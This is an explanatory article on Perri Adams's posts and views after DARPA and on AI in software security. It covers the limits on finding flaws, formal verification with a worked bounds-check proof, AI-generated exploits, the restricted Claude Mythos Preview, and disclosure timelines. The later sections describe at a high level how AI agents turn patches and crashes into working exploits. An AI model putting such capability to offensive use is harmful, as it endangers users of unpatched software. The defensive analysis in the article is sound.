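By then the contest's systems also faced competition from general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits argued that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching a large code base with Claude and learn little of use, while the contest's tools were much cheaper. Brunson has an interest in that comparison, though the finalists had been forced to consider cost.

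Volunteers who maintain open-source projects now receive so many AI-generated security reports that some have stopped accepting any, according to Otto (2026) in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*. They did not have this problem in 2023. Carney had wanted to avoid adding to their work, so AIxCC rewarded a tested patch more highly than a report. Some finalists told DARPA that maintainers had adopted fixes nearly identical to the ones their systems suggested, though maintainers still have to read each patch to know whether it is good.

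## Leaving DARPA, later posts and public views on AI and hacking

Adams had moved from I2O to the DARPA director's office by August 2024, when Conference Intel lists her as a special assistant. According to DARPA's staff biography, she advised people at the agency and across the US government on next-generation AI and cybersecurity technology.

Adams had left DARPA by May 2025, when she gave the keynote *Automating Your Job?* at OffensiveCon, a Berlin conference on offensive security. The speaker's note for the talk lists her as a former special assistant. DARPA's page still describes the job in the present tense, probably because nobody has updated it. No public source gives a reason for her departure.

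By August 2025 Adams was a fellow at Dartmouth College's Institute for Security, Technology, and Society, which some of her biographies call the Institute for Security Technology Studies. That month she spoke on the AIxCC stage at DEF CON with Alexei Bulazel, the National Security Council's senior director for cyber, according to the *def con 33* programme. By September she was also an adjunct professor at the Alperovitch Institute at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies. A speaker biography from NDSS, an academic security symposium, lists both university posts. Ringzer0's *Advisory Board // Perri Adams* lists her as an adviser to Countermeasure, a security conference in Ottawa. Nobody appears to have announced a newer post by December 2026.

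### Two limits on finding flaws

People who worry about dangerous AI often name hacking as a skill to watch, but few people are experts in it. In the OffensiveCon abstract, Adams argued that the AI community needs people who practise offensive security to understand what models can and cannot do. She thought it would take years to learn the full effect of AI on reverse engineering and exploit development. She also pointed to the halting problem and state explosion as "fundamental realities of computer science".

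The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

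The same is true of vulnerabilities. If you take any harmless program and add a final line that writes past the end of a piece of memory, that line runs only if everything before it finishes. A perfect flaw detector would therefore also be a perfect halting checker. This rules out a tool that is right about every possible program, but not one that finds most flaws in real software, or one that proves some programs safe and answers "don't know" for the rest. Human experts face the same limit, so it is no reason to expect AI to do worse than they do.

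State explosion is the rapid growth in the number of situations a program can be in. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions allow about a billion routes through a program, which a computer running a million tests a second could cover in 18 minutes. Sixty decisions would take it more than 36,000 years. The problem is especially bad in programs that do several things at once. In *augmenting agile*, Wayne counted almost 40 million possible behaviours in one example. Many were impossible or duplicates, but hundreds or thousands remained to test, and a single bad one could crash the system.

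Nobody can test everything, but an attacker needs only one bad route, and a person or model that reads code well can guess where to look. Only experiments can show how well models guess, and designing them takes people who know what makes a target hard. Making the tests hard enough has since become difficult. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

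In her keynote at BSides Canberra on 26 September 2025, Adams discussed the search for software vulnerabilities and asked how AI was changing the way they get introduced. The AIxCC results had shown a month earlier how well AI could find them. The published abstract contains her questions but not her answers.

### What a proof engine checks

In May 2026 Adams discussed formal verification, a way to keep flaws out of software, as a guest on the Three Buddy Problem podcast at Ekoparty Miami, a hacker conference. The summary from Security Conversations, which publishes the podcast, describes formal verification as a once-niche corner of computer science that language models have suddenly made essential. It gives few reasons for this and does not separate Adams's views from the hosts'.

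Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program has a stated property. A fuzzer could try a billion names in a 64-character name field without a crash, and the next name might still cause one. A proof covers every name at once:

1. The programmer states the property: the program never writes outside the field's 64 places, numbered 0 to 63.
2. The program copies one character at a time, and continues only while its position is below 64.
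3. The position starts at 0. Each round therefore begins somewhere from 0 to 63, writes inside the field, and moves the position up by one, to 64 at most.
4. No round can write outside the field, however long the name is.

If the programmer had typed "64 or below" instead of "below 64", the third step would fail, because a round could begin at position 64, one place past the end.

A proof engine is software that checks arguments like this one. In Lean, a widely used example, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, whether the author is a professor or a language model. This suits language models because their mistakes often look convincing to a reader, but the kernel rejects them. The model can then use the error message to try again.

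According to the podcast summary, verifiers and proof engines are the key to effective AI. The need for verifiers probably also explains why vulnerability research is so far ahead of threat intelligence (the study of who is attacking whom), another topic of the episode. No program can confirm which government was behind an attack the way a crash confirms that a bug exists.

Until recently, few developers used formal verification. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, attributed this to a shortage of specialists and suggested that AI could soon fill the gap. Galois, a formal methods company, reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. By April 2026, a Microsoft team had used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data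 structures, producing more than 100,000 lines of checked proofs in weeks, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

Textbook algorithms are a good place to start because everyone agrees on what they should do. Most software has no such agreed description, and a proof covers only the property it states. The proof above would still pass if the program cut two long names down to the same 64 characters and confused their owners' accounts. The AIxCC patch that left the wrong colours at the edges of pictures had a similar problem, since no test described the right colours, and a proof would have caught the error only if someone had first specified those colours.

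People therefore still have work to do before the proof begins. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, published an example based on file compression. The requirement is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. AI turns this into a formal statement, which a person reviews or tests on sample inputs. After that, AI writes the code, divides the proof into smaller claims and proves each one, and the kernel checks the whole proof. One version of the theorem applies only to inputs smaller than one gibibyte (a little over a billion bytes), a limit that anyone relying on it has to know.

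### Security checks inside code-writing tools

The podcast episode also argued for building security checks into tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A flaw is easiest to fix while the programmer is still working on the code and nobody has installed it. Fixing it then also saves a volunteer from reading a bug report later.

Many of the flaws that such checks would catch are old. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, gave an example on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Withers, 2025). A website asks for a username and passes the text to its database, but the visitor types a database command instead, and the database runs it. Programmers were making this mistake in 2007 and still make it. AI tools could make it more common by letting people who have never heard of it write software, or prevent it by checking for it every time. Withers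 thought the outcome would depend partly on whether buyers compared coding models on security as well as performance.

A model that checks its own code may miss the mistake it has just made, so the check works best when it does not depend on the model's judgement. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* similarly called language models unreliable for writing code without human review and formal verification. Justin Cappos, who helped develop the format of AIxCC, said in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that tools that search for flaws had done better than expected on complex vulnerabilities, but that many AI-generated bug reports were "a lot of junk".

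### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

One part of the interview is titled "Why this is bigger for defense than for offense". Judging by the rest of the conversation, the reason is probably formal verification. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender who relies on testing has to find them all. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in a program at once, and attackers have no equivalent.

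The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, an interview with former I2O director Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services, took this idea further. Its introduction predicted that within a generation or two language models would write code more securely than any person, and that society could then rewrite much of its software and permanently lower the risk of attack.

Other guests at Ekoparty were less hopeful. According to Security Conversations, Aaron Portnoy, an early organiser of the hacking contest Pwn2Own, discussed why offence had "just transcended defense" and warned of a "patching apocalypse" if the discovery of flaws grew tenfold overnight. Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski, three senior figures in the industry, said in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could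 fix them, and that they expected the next two years to favour attackers.

Withers had set out the case that AI could favor attackers in the 2025 report *Tipping the Scales*. He accepted that automation had generally helped defenders, who need tools that can watch large networks. But he told Frazier that this might not hold for the newest models. Older security software cost almost nothing to run again, whereas a modern model finds more the longer it runs. Defenders may therefore have to match an attacker's spending, and some will be unable to afford it.

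Withers was also concerned about how quickly attackers could exploit a patched flaw. A developer who publishes a patch for open-source software also shows attackers where the flaw was. Withers described a model that monitors every public code change, identifies the ones that fix security problems, writes exploits for them and searches for unpatched machines. In December 2025 he thought models could do this only for the simplest flaws. Within a year, Shehada and Qian's Android exploits had shown that public models could do much more, typically in less than a day. Users who waited a few days to install an update used to be fairly safe, but that delay now gives an attacker enough time to exploit the flaw.

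Models have also become better at the slow work of turning a flaw into a working exploit. In 2025 they mostly read code and wrote reports, many of which were wrong. An agent can now run an exploit, find out why it failed and improve it until a simple crash becomes a full exploit chain. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* argues that this makes many existing defences useless, because they worked mainly by making exploits tedious to write.

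### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Ganglani (2026) reports in *AI Pentesting Agents* that the model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Adams's interview covered the debate over whether Mythos was too dangerous to release, but the interview summary does not give her position.

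Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. Better exploitation seems to help attackers more than defenders, who can patch a flaw without exploiting it. But developers can also use working exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, which was the idea behind INGOTS.

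Restricting the model gave defenders only a short head start. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models had also become much better at hacking by August.

So far the attackers' gains have been easier to see. An exploit works as soon as someone finishes it, whereas a patch helps only after users install it, and a verified replacement takes even longer. The claim about defence could still prove right for software that somebody maintains and can afford to rebuild, but it is much less convincing for an old router or medical device that will never receive another update.

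### "Every LLM bug is a public bug"

The interview ended with the idea that any bug a language model finds is public by default. Federico Kirschbaum of XBOW discussed the same claim in another episode recorded at Ekoparty. The claim challenges coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and both keep quiet until a patch is ready. This silence, called an embargo, makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. When thousands of people can run the same model on the same code, somebody else may well find it.

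Open-source developers argued about this on the oss-security mailing list in May 2026. One participant wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that if the other finder is a criminal, attacks will begin while the developers are still keeping their embargo. A company that had reported a dozen flaws to the cloud software project OpenStack disagreed. It replied in the same thread (ROI AI, 2026) that the project had not yet called any of its reports a duplicate, and complained that a serious one had become public. A dozen reports are too few to show how often people find the same flaw, and the company has an interest in having its reports taken seriously.

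On 19 August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to help find a flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduced. Within two days they had confirmed that attackers could use it to run their own code on sites built with Drupal or WordPress, without logging in. Wiz reported the flaw on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged it four weeks later and released a patch on 21 October, 63 days after the discovery. The timeline lists no attacks in between, though it would not include any that went unnoticed.

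If Wiz had published the flaw at once, every affected site would have been exposed with no patch available. The claim makes more sense as advice that developers should work as urgently as if an attacker already had the bug, even while they keep it secret. By that standard, four weeks was too long to wait for an acknowledgement. Sending a tested patch with the report, as AIxCC encouraged, could shorten the delay if the developers had time to check it.
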